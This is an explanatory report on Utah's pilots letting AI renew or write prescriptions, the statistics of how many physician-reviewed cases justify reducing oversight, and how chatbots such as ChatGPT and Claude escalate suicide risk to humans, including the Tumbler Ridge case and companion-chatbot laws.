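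Utah went further in October 2026 by letting AI write first prescriptions. *Utah launches health care AI push with new clinical pilots, outside evaluators* (Stevens, 2026) reported new pilots in acne care and in physical therapy after childbirth. Nolla Health runs the acne pilot, and its AI may diagnose mild acne and prescribe topical treatments such as tretinoin, clindamycin and azelaic acid. It can't prescribe pills, including isotretinoin, which can cause birth defects. The system must block or escalate requests from anyone who is under 18, pregnant or breastfeeding, or who has severe acne.

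The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy requires two independent physicians to approve every prescription in Nolla's first stage. The company can apply to move to the next stage after hundreds of cases with at least 95% agreement and no missed "hard stops", conditions that should always make the AI refuse or escalate. If a severe adverse event occurs, Nolla must tell the state within 24 hours and return to full physician review.

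| | Doctronic | Legion | Nolla |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the AI may prescribe | Renewals of about 190 common drugs | Renewals of some psychiatric drugs | First prescriptions of skin treatments for acne |
| Prior review | 250 patients, now 250 prescriptions per medication group | 250 requests | Every case, by two physicians |
| Agreement needed to move on | No published figure | Above 98% | At least 95%, with no missed hard stops |
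| Retrospective review | All decisions for 1,000 patients | 1,000 requests | Weekly |
| Sampled review | 5–10% a month | Monthly random sample | At least 10% a month |

Nolla's agreement threshold is lower than Legion's, even though diagnosing a condition is harder than renewing a drug. The lower risk of harm may justify this, since the wrong acne cream is usually much less dangerous than the wrong decision about an antidepressant. The rule on hard stops is also a better safety test than the agreement rate, because two physicians might reasonably prefer different creams, but an AI that prescribes to someone it should have excluded has clearly made an error.

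Under Nolla's rule, a prescription goes ahead only if both physicians approve it. Doctronic's 97% counts a renewal as appropriate if either physician approves it. If both had to approve, Doctronic's figure would be at most 91%, which would also fall below Nolla's threshold.

August AI's pilot covers only prescription renewals for stable patients. Under the office's general rules for renewal pilots, physicians must check every renewal at first. The company's AI can send renewals directly to a pharmacist only after the company meets the benchmarks in its agreement.

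### Is a renewal a clinical decision?

On 20 April 2026 the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) asked the state to suspend Doctronic's pilot immediately. The Board, which advises the state on licensing physicians, had learned of the pilot only after it went live. It argued that each renewal requires a clinician to look for side effects, new interactions and signs that the drug no longer works. Without that check, a patient might stay on an outdated treatment for months or years.

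The state refused the next day. Officials replied in the Utah Division of Professional Licensing's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) that several medical professionals had vetted the plan before launch, and that the pilot already met the normal standard of care because a physician was reviewing every renewal.

That was a good reason not to suspend phase one, but it didn't answer the Board's main objection. The pilot is meant to find out whether physicians can stop reviewing every renewal, and the Board thinks they shouldn't. Officials can't cite that review to defend the later phases, which remove it.

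The Board also suggested that financial motives had overridden patient safety. Officials denied this and wrote that the state doesn't promote any private company. The title of the state's January news release, *Utah and Doctronic Announce Groundbreaking Partnership for AI Prescription Medication Renewals*, makes the denial less convincing. But these exchanges contain no evidence that the state stood to gain financially, and it has since set up a joint working group with the Board.

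Public Citizen (2026), a consumer advocacy group, backed the suspension. In a May 2026 letter, it argued that a clinician who has meaningfully reviewed the patient's circumstances should remain responsible for every renewal. It also warned that physicians under pressure to work quickly might approve the AI's output without much thought. If so, phase one would be less safe than the state claims, and its agreement rates would be inflated.

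Public Citizen also objected to the evidence behind the pilot. Doctronic's proposal relies on a company study of 500 urgent-care telehealth visits, in which the AI's main diagnosis matched the clinician's in 81% of cases and its treatment plan matched in 99.2%. The study provides evidence about new complaints, such as a sore throat, but doesn't test whether the software would notice that a patient's kidney function had slowly worsened on a drug they had taken for years.

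In June, the American College of Physicians (2026) urged the Board to oppose autonomous renewals until independent evidence shows that they are safe, though it didn't call for suspension. It argued that agreement rates alone can't show safety, and asked for studies of whether the AI misses important problems, contributes to medication errors or treats some groups of patients worse than others.

The College is right about agreement rates, because a physician and an AI can agree on a renewal and both be wrong, especially if both rely on the same incomplete interview. To find such errors, someone would have to follow patients for several months and compare their hospital visits, side effects and missed doses with those of similar patients who used an ordinary clinic. The office has acknowledged that it doesn't yet have robust evidence of benefits, because it planned to measure most of them in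 later phases.

Utah argues that the pilot should continue because the present system also harms people. In its May *Policy Memorandum* (2026), the office cites an estimate that about 125,000 American deaths a year are linked to not taking medicines as prescribed. Doctronic's other co-founder, Matt Pavelle, told Fierce Healthcare that about 30% of the problem comes from difficulty getting prescriptions. Even if he is right, a renewal service would help only some of these people, and the pilot hasn't yet measured how many. But some critics compare the AI with a careful physician who knows the patient, and many patients don't have one.

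### What the AI doesn't know about the patient

The memorandum deals mostly with health records. Surescripts shows which drugs a patient has collected, but a full health record may also contain blood tests, blood pressure readings, new diagnoses and a note that a specialist stopped the drug last month. The office considered three options:

- Option A would allow a renewal only if Doctronic could retrieve the patient's record or the patient agreed to a free telehealth appointment.
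- Option B would require Doctronic to recommend one of these and record the reason if the patient declined.
- Option C would change nothing.

The office recommended Option B, arguing that Option A would hold Doctronic to a higher standard than other services. Physicians often approve renewals from a queue without studying the record, and a Utah pharmacist can already provide an emergency refill without the prescriber's approval. Option A might also exclude people without a regular doctor, who make up about 22% of Utah adults by one estimate.

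These points are reasonable, though the office concedes that a pharmacist may know the patient, that an emergency physician can examine them, and that past records matter most in long-term illness. But its recommendation also relies on physicians reviewing every renewal in phase one. In phase two, nobody would look at the case before the pharmacy received it, so that reason no longer applies and a missing blood test would matter more. The office could have chosen Option B for phase one and Option A for later phases, at least for the riskier drugs.

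Another of the memorandum's reasons is that Doctronic's list excludes drugs that need routine laboratory monitoring, which is hard to reconcile with its own proposals. The memorandum recommends blood tests for people taking chlorthalidone, a diuretic on the list, and up-to-date laboratory results for those taking apixaban, rivaroxaban or clopidogrel. For the last three, it also proposes a physician visit after about 90 days and questions about bleeding before every renewal, with any worrying answer going to a physician.

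These proposals would make the pilot considerably safer, though less automatic for some patients, which is appropriate given how much more harm a wrong renewal of a blood thinner could do. The slides for the Board list better health-record requirements and a clearer process for certain drugs among the pilot's changes, but give no details.

### Liability and scope creep

Michelle Mello, a health law professor at Stanford, examined the agreement in *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026). According to TechTarget, she found it unclear how accountable Doctronic would be if its AI's errors injured patients.

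The office's memorandum supports that concern. Doctronic's terms of service stated that the company "cannot be held liable for medical malpractice" and capped damages at the greater of $200 or six months of fees. The office proposed deleting the malpractice waiver and lifting the cap for renewals. Its FAQ now states that companies in the program can't broadly disclaim liability for medical harm, and must either carry malpractice insurance that covers AI or insure themselves. Mello notes in Stanford Law School's *Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI* that courts haven't yet settled how liability would work in such a case.

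Mello considers most of the drugs on the list low-risk and is more worried about scope creep, in which approving one limited use of AI soon leads to many broader ones. Utah already shows signs of this. Within a year of signing the first agreement, the state had moved from renewals to first prescriptions, and its slides mention about 40 new proposals. Pavelle hopes to add injectable drugs for diabetes and weight loss to Doctronic's list once the system has proved safe. Each pilot has its own limits, so expansion isn't necessarily a mistake, but the state approved Nolla's pilot before Doctronic had published any results from renewals that no physician had checked first.

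Mello is also listed as a member of the state's advisory group on health care AI, which suggests officials are at least willing to hear from critics. The same slides include licensing AI as one of several long-term options.

### Why hasn't the FDA stepped in?

Utah can waive only its own rules, and software that sends renewals by itself doesn't fit the federal exemption for decision support. Gerke, Parikh and Cohen examined the pilot in the *New England Journal of Medicine* (cited in Pharmacy Times, 2026). Public Citizen draws on their work and Mello's to argue that autonomous prescribing systems are probably medical devices and need federal scrutiny.

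The FDA has signalled that it doesn't plan to intervene, according to Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026), but that isn't the same as clearing the product. Doctronic hasn't had to show the FDA the kind of trial that IDx ran before its software could diagnose eye disease alone, and the FDA could still change its mind. Utah says its agreements don't interfere with the FDA's authority over devices. For now, Utah's office is the main body deciding how much evidence is enough.

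A hospital in another state can't treat the FDA's restraint as permission, because its own state's licensing laws still apply. Doctronic has talked to regulators in Arizona, and Pavelle has pointed to programs in Texas and Wyoming that could offer similar relief.

### Where the pilots stand in late 2026

Doctronic was still in phase one when Fierce Healthcare reported on the May results. There is no public sign that any medication group had moved to phase two by early December. The state has started an independent evaluation to check the company's data, but doesn't appear to have published the findings. Bruce (2026), in *Utah's AI physician experiment expands*, reported in October that two large health systems, Intermountain and University of Utah Health, had signed on to the program.

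Doctronic's 12-month term was due to end in late October 2026. The signed agreement allowed the company to request one extension of up to 12 months, at least 30 days before the term ended. According to the office's FAQ, the law allows up to two extensions, and continuing the pilot requires a decision. No decision on Doctronic appears to be public. If the office granted an extension, the company may have until late 2027 to move its drugs through the remaining phases. Otherwise, the waivers have expired and Utah's ordinary licensing rules apply to the company again.

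## How many reviewed cases are enough to stop reviewing every case?

Utah's agreement with Doctronic would let physicians stop approving renewals in advance after 250 cases, and stop reading every renewal after another 1,000. The agreement gives no basis for these numbers. How much these cases prove depends on how many mistakes physicians find, which patients the cases cover and how physicians review them.

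### What a clean run proves

Suppose physicians check 250 renewals and find no serious error. The AI may still make serious errors. If it makes one in every 500 cases, it has about a 60% chance of getting through 250 without any.

The highest error rate that is still plausible takes a few lines to work out. If the true rate is p, each case is free of error with probability 1 − p, and n cases in a row are all free of error with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. By convention, statisticians look for the rate at which such a clean run would happen only 5% of the time:

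**(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05**

Taking logarithms gives n·ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so:

**p ≈ 3/n**

By the rule of three, if reviewers find no serious errors in 250 cases, the true rate could still be as high as 1.2% at 95% confidence. After 1,000 such cases, it could be as high as 0.3%. A clinic that sends 1,000 renewals a week could therefore have no serious errors in 250 reviewed cases and still make 12 a week. It would need about 3,000 cases without a serious error to show that the rate is below one in 1,000.

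Doctors have used the rule for decades. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* recommends it to surgeons who might assume that a technique is safe because nothing has gone wrong yet, and credits a 1983 paper by the statistician Hanley. The 95% confidence level is a choice, and *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies* gives a formula for other levels. At 99%, the 3 becomes about 4.6, so 250 clean cases allow a true rate of up to 1.8%.

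### What a pass mark guarantees

Physicians rarely agree with an AI every time, so a pass mark usually allows a few disagreements. According to the Utah Department of Commerce, Legion Health's pass marks allow at most four disagreements in the first 250 requests and nine in the next 1,000.

Four disagreements in 250 cases is 1.6%, but the true rate could be higher if the sample contained unusually few disagreements by chance. *How many to sample?* (Hampton, MacKenzie and Forsyth, 2019) explains an exact way to calculate an upper limit on the true rate, and applies it to animal welfare monitoring. The limit is the rate at which a sample would have that few disagreements or fewer only 5% of the time. It is about 3.6% for four in 250 and about 1.6% for nine in 1,000.

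So an AI can pass the "above 98%" test without showing that its true agreement rate is above 98%. To show that at 95% confidence, it could have at most one disagreement in 250 cases, but the test allows four. To show a true rate above 99%, it could have at most four in 1,000, but the test for that rate allows nine.

Regulators may not want to be that strict, because a good system can fail by chance. An AI with a true disagreement rate of 0.5% would fail the one-disagreement test more than a third of the time. Manufacturers face the same problem when they test a sample from a batch of goods. NIST's *What kinds of Lot Acceptance Sampling Plans (LASPs) are there?*, part of the US standards agency's statistics handbook, calls the chance of rejecting a good batch the producer's risk and the chance of accepting a bad one the consumer's risk. Plotting the chance of passing against the true defect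 rate shows both risks. The table shows the chance of passing each of Legion's two tests at different true disagreement rates, assuming the cases are independent.

| True disagreement rate | Chance of passing the first test (at most 4 in 250) | Chance of passing the second test (at most 9 in 1,000) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 99% | 97% |
| 1% | 89% | 46% |
| 2% | 44% | Under 1% |
| 3% | 13% | Almost none |

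The second test is much better at stopping a poor system, but at that stage physicians review cases after the renewals have gone out, so patients are exposed to the risk while the system is being tested. An AI with a true disagreement rate of 3% has about a one in eight chance of reaching that stage, where physicians would object to about 30 renewals that patients could already have collected.

More cases help, but telling two similar rates apart takes a great many. One study re-examined by Hampton and colleagues recorded 167 deaths among 9,540 sheep on ships, or 1.75%, against an industry limit of 2%. Even with that many animals, the evidence that the true rate was below the limit only just passed the usual statistical test.

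### 250 cases of what?

Doctronic's original list had 192 drugs, so 250 patients would have averaged 1.3 cases per drug if each patient renewed one. Even under the later rule of 250 prescriptions for each medication group, the roughly 50 drugs for inflammation and pain would average five cases each, and five cases without an error are compatible with an error rate of 45%.

In practice, most reviewed cases would involve common drugs and common kinds of patients, leaving few cases to test the AI on rare ones. Suppose that 240 of the 250 reviewed patients are straightforward and ten have failing kidneys, and that the AI wrongly renews a drug for one in ten such patients on average. It would have a 35% chance of getting all ten right, and a single mistake would still leave its overall agreement rate at 99.6%.

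*Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, a review of drug safety methods, points out that the rule of three also applies within subgroups. The ten patients with failing kidneys therefore need their own calculation, and ten cases without an error are only weak evidence that the AI is safe for such patients.

The usual remedy is a stratified sample, in which the clinic divides cases into groups and reviews a fixed number from each. About 300 cases with no errors in a group would put its error rate below 1% at 95% confidence. Doing this for each of 190 drugs would take about 57,000 cases, so the clinic has to combine drugs. Grouping them by how a renewal could go wrong makes more sense than grouping them by the disease they treat. One group could contain drugs that need a recent kidney test, and another drugs that cause bleeding. To estimate the overall error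 rate, the clinic would weight each group's error rate by the group's share of ordinary renewals.

### Agreement is not correctness

So far, these calculations have treated a disagreement as an error and an agreement as a correct decision. Neither is safe to assume. As in the earlier rule for when review pays, let p be the AI's error rate, d the share of its errors that reviewers correct, and f the share of its correct decisions that they wrongly overrule. The disagreement rate they report is then:

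**p·d + (1 − p)·f**

If reviewers wrongly object to 2% of correct decisions, they would agree with a flawless AI 98% of the time, and it would fail Legion's first test more often than it passed. If reviewers approve everything without reading it, any AI would score 100%. A pass mark based on agreement therefore gives a company a reason to prefer lenient reviewers.

Missed errors also weaken the rule of three. If reviewers catch only half of the serious errors, finding none in 250 cases is compatible with a true rate as high as about 2.4%, twice the 1.2% the rule gives. Reviewers who can see the AI's answer tend to be swayed by it. *From Black-Box Confidence to Measurable Trust in Clinical AI* (Zabolotnii, Holinko and Antonenko, 2026) cites research in which both patients and clinicians overrated confident, well-worded output.

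Blinded review removes that influence. The physician sees the patient's information but not the AI's recommendation and records a decision, and the clinic then compares the two. If they differ, another physician judges both without knowing which one came from the AI. This physician should also examine some cases where the two agreed, since both could be wrong. Blinded review takes longer than approving a draft, but during prior review a clinic could do much of it with little extra work by hiding the recommendation until the physician has entered a decision.

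Some disagreements between the AI and a clinician are ordinary differences of opinion, and in others the AI may be right. In the company study attached to Doctronic's agreement with the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, experts reviewed cases where the two had made different diagnoses and judged the AI's performance superior in 36.1% of them, though the company had an interest in that result.

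Disagreements also need grading by how much harm they could do. Otherwise, a disagreement over whether to renew for 60 days or 90 counts against the AI as much as a dangerous interaction that the physician caught. Doctronic has graded its own disagreements this way, but someone outside the company should preferably do it, without knowing which decision was the AI's. The state could then set a separate limit for each kind, such as no serious errors in 300 cases and minor disagreements in up to 5%.

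Even blinded and graded review can't replace following patients over time and comparing them with similar patients elsewhere. *Real world safety of methoxyflurane analgesia in the emergency setting*, a study of an inhaled painkiller, was designed for 1,250 patients, the same number as Doctronic's first two phases under the original agreement. If none of them developed liver problems, the true rate would be below 2.4 per 1,000. But the researchers expected about 16 cases, so they added a comparison group of similar size. Patients on long-term drugs will also fall ill whoever renews their prescriptions, so their outcomes need a comparison too.

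### What a monthly sample can find

Once review of every case ends, physicians would read 5–10% of Doctronic's renewals each month. Suppose the AI handles 2,000 renewals a month and gets 0.5% of them, or ten, wrong. The chance that a 5% sample of 100 cases contains at least one error is 1 − 0.995¹⁰⁰, or about 39%. For a 10% sample of 200 cases, it is about 63%. If physicians notice only half of the errors they read, their chances of catching at least one are about 22% and 39%.

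If an AI makes an error in 1 of every 200 cases, the rule of three implies that a clinic needs to sample about 600 cases to have a 95% chance of including at least one error. At 100 sampled cases a month, that takes six months, and the AI will have made about 60 errors by then.

Sampling is better at detecting a sudden breakdown. Suppose the clinic investigates whenever a monthly sample of 100 contains three or more errors. At the usual error rate of 0.5%, this rule would cause a false alarm about once every six years. If a faulty update raised the rate to 5%, the clinic would have an 88% chance of noticing in the first full month. But if the rate doubled to 1%, the chance would be only 8%.

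The number of cases reviewed matters, not the percentage. For a drug with 200 renewals a month, a 5% sample is ten cases. If 0.5% of renewals contain an error, that sample has only about a 5% chance of including one. Agreements should therefore set a minimum number of cases for each risk group. Suppose that six of the ten errors in 2,000 monthly renewals are among 200 high-risk cases. A sample of 100 drawn entirely from those 200 would almost certainly include at least one error. Some of the sample must still come from the other 1,800 to check whether they were correctly labeled low-risk.

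The agreement should also specify what happens after a bad sample. NIST explains that manufacturers commonly inspect every item in a rejected batch and replace the defective ones. A clinic could likewise review all of that month's renewals and phone the affected patients, though some would already have taken the tablets.

### Stopping early or carrying on

A fixed total of 250 cases can be wasteful. If the AI makes five serious errors in the first 20 cases, there is little point in finishing the test. If its results are borderline after 250, reviewing more cases would be more useful than deciding then whether to stop reviewing every case.

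Quality control has long had methods for deciding how many items to check. In one double-sampling plan from Auburn University's *Sequential Acceptance Testing*, an inspector checks 50 items, accepts the batch if at most one is defective and rejects it if more than four are. If two to four are defective, the inspector checks another 100 and accepts the batch if no more than four of the 150 are defective. These limits are far too loose for prescriptions, since a batch with 8% defects would still pass about 8% of the time. But the two-stage structure would suit a clinic, which could extend prior review when the first results were unclear.

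A sequential test goes further by allowing a decision after every case. Accendo Reliability gives the formulas for the standard version, the sequential probability ratio test. The clinic chooses an acceptable error rate, say 0.5%, and an unacceptable one, say 2%. An error is four times as likely at the unacceptable rate, so each error multiplies the evidence against the AI by four. A correct case is slightly less likely at that rate, so it multiplies the evidence by about 0.985. The evidence starts at 1. With a 5% risk each of wrongly passing and wrongly failing the AI, the clinic ends prior review if the evidence falls to 1/19 and fails the AI if the evidence reaches 19.

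On these numbers, prior review could end after 194 cases without an error. Each error would add about 92 cases, so with one error review would end after 287. The AI would fail immediately if it made three errors in the first 82 cases. The clinic has to set these limits before it starts. If it checked the results every day and stopped when they seemed good enough, a poor system would have many chances to pass by luck.

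Stopping early is less suitable for harms that take months to appear, because the clinic may finish its test before the first patient falls ill. The clinic also shouldn't use a quick run of easy cases as a reason to stop reviewing cases from groups it has barely tested.

All these tests also assume that the AI's future cases will be like the ones physicians reviewed. BSI's *Sequential sampling plans for inspection by attributes*, an industrial inspection standard, gives the example of using its plans on a process "under statistical control", meaning one that is stable apart from chance variation. An AI system may stop meeting that condition when its developer updates the model or the state adds a drug. For a new drug, the clinic should start a new count. After a software update, it could first run the old cases through the new version and have physicians examine every answer that changed.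 If any of the new answers were dangerous, prior review should resume and the count should restart from zero.

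## When should a chatbot pass a conversation to a human?

In Utah's prescribing pilots, most of the triggers for passing a case to a human are facts that software can ask about or look up, such as a pregnancy or a dose that doesn't match the pharmacy's records. A chatbot that talks with the public has to judge from someone's words whether they are in danger, and it often has no clinician to take over the conversation.

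OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimated that 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users show explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. Dataconomy's *OpenAI data reveals 0.15% of ChatGPT users express suicidal thoughts* (2025) put this at over a million people a week, since ChatGPT had more than 800 million weekly users at the time.

### One conversation, step by step

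Suppose a 19-year-old student has spent an hour asking ChatGPT about coursework, and then writes that their family would be better off without them.

A classifier, a small AI model that scans the conversation, first scores the text for risk, and the developer decides in advance what score raises a flag. A single message may not reveal the risk, so OpenAI also uses safety summaries, described in *ChatGPT recognize context in sensitive conversations*, to help the model recognise risk that builds up over time. The classifier can miss real risk or flag a harmless conversation. OpenAI admitted in 2025, in *Helping people when they need it most*, that harmful content had sometimes got through because the classifier underestimated its severity.

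Next, the reply changes, also without a person deciding. In September 2025 OpenAI began sending some conversations that showed acute distress to a slower reasoning model, which OpenAI said applied safety guidelines more consistently, according to Axios' *OpenAI to safeguard ChatGPT for teens and people in crisis* (2025). For most people in distress, the reply is the main thing the service does for them, so its quality matters more than any later step. Good replies are harder to produce in long conversations. In tests described in Anthropic's *Protecting well-being of users*, Claude Opus 4.5, a model from late 2025, responded appropriately to 98.6% of single high-risk messages but in only 86% of longer scenarios.

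The service then offers a crisis line. The student decides whether to call and, if they do, has to explain everything again to a stranger. Anthropic's *Crisis Helpline Support in Claude* states that the company doesn't send conversations to helplines. This protects privacy, but nobody at the helpline knows about the student unless the student gets in touch.

OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) describes an optional feature that lets adults name a friend or relative for ChatGPT to alert. If the software detects a serious concern, ChatGPT tells the user that it may notify their contact and suggests ways to reach out to that person themselves. A small team of trained reviewers, who may read the conversation, then decides whether to send the alert, and aims to do so within an hour.

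The alert contains only a notice that self-harm came up in a worrying way and a request that the contact check in, with no transcript. If the student never named a contact, the process ends with the crisis line. If the student had been 16, with an account linked to a parent's, moderators could have alerted the parent instead. No clinician hears about the conversation, because ChatGPT doesn't have one for each user.

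### Why most flags are false

Take a million weekly users, of whom 0.15%, or 1,500, are at risk. Assume, for illustration, that the classifier flags 95% of those people (its sensitivity) and ignores 99% of everyone else (its specificity).

- True flags: 1,500 × 0.95 = 1,425
- Missed cases: 1,500 − 1,425 = 75
- False flags: 998,500 × 0.01 = 9,985

Only 1,425 of the 11,410 flags are right, or about one in eight. The classifier is quite accurate, but people who aren't at risk outnumber those who are by more than 600 to one, so even a 1% error rate among them produces most of the flags.

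The same problem affects the 0.15% estimate. A classifier with 99% specificity would flag about 1% of users even if none were suicidal, nearly seven times OpenAI's figure. OpenAI must have used a more specific method or corrected for false flags. It also warns that its estimates may change materially.

If a moderator needs five minutes per flag and can read for 30 hours a week, reviewing 11,410 flags in a week would take about 32 moderators. A service with 800 million users would need roughly 25,000. A company can reduce that number by raising the classifier's threshold, which makes it miss more people, or by adding a second automated check before anyone reads the conversation.

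| Setting, per million weekly users | True flags | Missed cases | False flags | Share of flags that are right | Moderators needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% sensitivity, 99% specificity | 1,425 | 75 | 9,985 | 12% | 32 |
| Higher threshold: 80% sensitivity, 99.9% specificity | 1,200 | 300 | 999 | 55% | 6 |
| Original threshold, then a second check with 90% sensitivity and 95% specificity | 1,282 | 218 | 499 | 72% | 5 |

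On these numbers, the second check is better than the higher threshold in every column. But that assumes it makes different mistakes from the original classifier. If both programs mistake song lyrics for a statement of intent, the second check will remove far fewer false flags.

The right threshold also depends on what happens after a flag. Let q be the chance that a flag is right, B the benefit of acting on a right one, and h the harm of acting on a wrong one. Acting is worthwhile if q·B > (1 − q)·h, which rearranges to:

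**q > h / (B + h)**

Suppose a crisis banner does 50 units of good when someone needs it and 1 unit of harm when they don't. The banner is then worth showing if the chance that they need it is above about 2%. If a police visit does the same good but 25 units of harm when it isn't needed, the chance has to be above 33%. A flag that is right one time in eight would justify the banner but not the visit, so a service needs different thresholds for different responses.

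Moderators can't remove all the uncertainty. When OpenAI asked mental health clinicians to judge whether ChatGPT's replies in mental health conversations were desirable, the clinicians agreed with each other only 71–77% of the time. They were rating replies rather than risk, but a moderator who has to judge risk from one ambiguous conversation, and can't question the person, is unlikely to find the task easier.

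### What the developers do

OpenAI uses human moderators more than Anthropic does, according to what each has published. In *Our commitment to community safety* (2026), OpenAI explains that trained staff assess flagged accounts in context. They can dismiss the flag, ban the user or pass the case on for deeper investigation. If that investigation finds an imminent and credible risk to other people, OpenAI tells the police.

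Parents who link their account to their teenager's can't read the conversations, but OpenAI may alert them to signs of acute distress after a moderator reviews the conversation. OpenAI may also contact the police if a teenager is in danger and it can't reach the parents, according to *OpenAI adds tools to help parents protect teen users*, a news story reposted by The Carl Jackson Show. Constantin (2026) reports in *ChatGPT teen safety* that, since July 2026, OpenAI has also alerted parents if it closes a teenager's account over violence. All of this requires linked accounts, so a teenager who signs up alone gets only the model's reply and the crisis line.

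Anthropic's protocol for suicide and self-harm relies on software. When a classifier detects possible suicidal thoughts, Claude's website and app show a banner with local crisis services from ThroughLine, which maintains a directory of helplines. The banner also appears for people who are worried about someone else or are writing fiction about suicide. Anthropic would rather show an unnecessary banner than miss someone who needs it. This is reasonable because users can dismiss the banner and it doesn't affect their account. No person routinely reads the conversation as part of the protocol, though Anthropic has internal procedures for concerns that users or third parties report. Users must be adults, and the protocol doesn't include parental alerts.

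Common Sense Media's *AI Risk Assessment* (2026) found that Claude offered crisis resources when testers signalled a crisis and held firm when they pushed back or tried to change the subject.

Character.AI, whose users talk with invented characters, has mostly limited who can use the product. In 2024 it added a pop-up that directed people to a suicide helpline when they typed certain phrases about self-harm. Its later reports to parents covered how long a teenager spent on the service and with which characters. They left out what the teenager wrote, so they wouldn't reveal a crisis. In November 2025 the company barred under-18s from open-ended conversations with its characters. This removes the risk for teenagers whose age it identifies correctly, although some of them will confide in another chatbot.

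### The Tumbler Ridge dispute

In February 2026 an 18-year-old killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, and then took her own life. OpenAI had banned her ChatGPT account eight months earlier but did not tell the police. In a letter to a Canadian minister, OpenAI vice president O'Leary (2026) explained that the company's software had flagged the account and human reviewers had examined it but did not find the "credible and imminent planning" that OpenAI required before telling the police. After the shooting, OpenAI discovered that she had opened a second account.

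The dispute is over who at OpenAI wanted to contact the police. *Before Tumbler Ridge, Reporting Suggests OpenAI Made a Choice*, by the law firm Edelson, relays press reports that about a dozen employees reviewed the account and some wanted to contact the police. Edelson has publicly criticised OpenAI over the case. British Columbia sued in September 2026, alleging that the review team recommended a referral and that the company's leadership refused. No court has tested these claims. *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter’s chat history* (Weichel, 2026) reports that the province asked for the conversations and OpenAI declined to provide them. OpenAI has asked a court to dismiss dozens of similar claims by victims and families, arguing that they should be heard in British Columbia.

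Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, apologised to the town for not alerting the police, DW reports. OpenAI also no longer requires a user to mention a target, a method and a time before it considers a referral. O'Leary wrote that OpenAI would report the same account if it discovered it today.

The old threshold was weak because it required a threat to be imminent, which excludes people who are still months away from acting. The attack came eight months after the ban, so it probably wasn't imminent when the reviewers read the account. OpenAI's policy still uses the words "imminent and credible". If the account would now qualify, OpenAI must be interpreting those words more broadly than before, and users can't tell how much more broadly.

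But one terrible case isn't enough to determine where the threshold should be. If one user in a million is planning an attack, even a classifier with 99.9% specificity would raise about 1,000 false flags for every real one. To judge the old rule, we would need to know how many similar accounts OpenAI banned without telling the police, and how many of those users later hurt someone.

OpenAI made more than 200 police referrals between July and September 2026, but gave no breakdown by country, no earlier figure for comparison and no count of arrests (Rijo, 2026, *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*). One referral led to the arrest of a Brazilian farmer accused of discussing plans to kill his son. The farmer spent 54 days in custody before being released with an electronic tag. His lawyer denies the accusation and argues that OpenAI gave investigators only the farmer's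 messages, without ChatGPT's replies. A referral should include both sides of the conversation, because a threat can mean something very different if the chatbot suggested it or if it was part of a story.

The law offers little guidance so far. Therapists in California have had a duty since the 1970s to protect people whom a patient seriously threatens, but no court has applied a duty to warn to an AI company, according to *B.C. sues OpenAI* (Sharma, 2026). *B.C. attorney general seeks Criminal Code change* (The Canadian Press, 2026) reports that British Columbia has asked the federal government to change Canada's Criminal Code to make AI companies accountable.

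### When trained staff or a known adult can respond

A therapy chatbot with its own staff can do more than show a phone number. The best-known test is the Therabot trial, which Heinz, Jacobson and colleagues published in *NEJM AI* in 2025. They recruited 210 adults who had symptoms of depression or anxiety or were at high risk of an eating disorder. They randomly assigned 106 to get access to Therabot for four weeks and the other 104 to a waiting list.

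After four weeks, depression scores had fallen by about 6.1 points on a 27-point scale with Therabot and 2.6 points on the waiting list. Anxiety and eating concerns also improved more with Therabot. The FDA advisers' doubts about waiting-list trials apply to this trial too.

Clinicians and researchers read Therabot's messages after it sent them. They stepped in 15 times over safety concerns, such as suicidal thoughts, and 13 times to correct an inappropriate reply, such as medical advice. The trial therefore tested a chatbot supervised by staff, and it doesn't show what would have happened in those 28 cases if no one had read the messages.

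Reading everything was possible because there were only 106 users. At the same rate, a service with 10,000 similar users would need about 2,600 interventions over the same period, and someone would have to find the conversations that needed them. But flags would be much more reliable in a group like this. If 10% of users were at risk, about 91% of the flags from the classifier in the earlier example would be correct, compared with 12% among the general public. Human review is therefore far more practical for a clinic's patients than for everyone who uses a general assistant.

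Utah tried another arrangement in an earlier agreement with ElizaChat, whose wellbeing chatbot for teenagers sends severe cases to trusted adults. An adult who knows the teenager can check on them in person, which a helpline volunteer can't do. But that adult may be untrained, asleep when the message arrives, or, in some families, the cause of the distress. Such agreements should provide for a second contact in those cases and specify what happens if neither person responds.

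### What companion chatbot laws require

Illinois and Nevada restrict who may offer therapy. People already confide in software, so companion chatbot laws regulate what the software does when they mention suicide.

New York's law, which took effect in November 2025, requires operators of AI companions to make reasonable efforts to detect suicidal thoughts or self-harm and refer the user to a crisis service. Operators must also remind users that they aren't talking to a human, at the start and at least every three hours in a long conversation. The attorney general can seek penalties of up to $15,000 a day.

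California's SB 243 followed in January 2026. Operators of companion chatbots must have a protocol for preventing content about suicide and self-harm, which must include referring users who express thoughts of either to a crisis line. They must also publish the protocol and use evidence-based methods to measure suicidal ideation. Unlike New York's law, SB 243 lets people harmed by a violation sue for at least $1,000 per violation.

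Neither law requires a person to read the conversation or anyone to check whether the user called. Most other companion chatbot laws follow the same pattern. A company can comply with software alone. Under Inflection AI's *Crisis Prevention and Safety Protocol*, for example, the chatbot Pi acknowledges the user's distress, encourages them to seek support and directs them to ThroughLine's list of local services.

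This is a sensible minimum. Every operator can afford it, including those with no clinical staff, whereas a duty to read every flag would require about 32 moderators per million users, by the earlier estimate. But the law could require better evidence that it works. From July 2027, operators in California must report each year how many crisis referrals they issued. If a company reports 11,410, nobody will be able to tell from that figure whether 1,425 or 11,000 of those users were at risk, or how many contacted a helpline. A less accurate classifier could also produce more referrals, which would make the company look more careful.

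### Privacy, silence and false alarms

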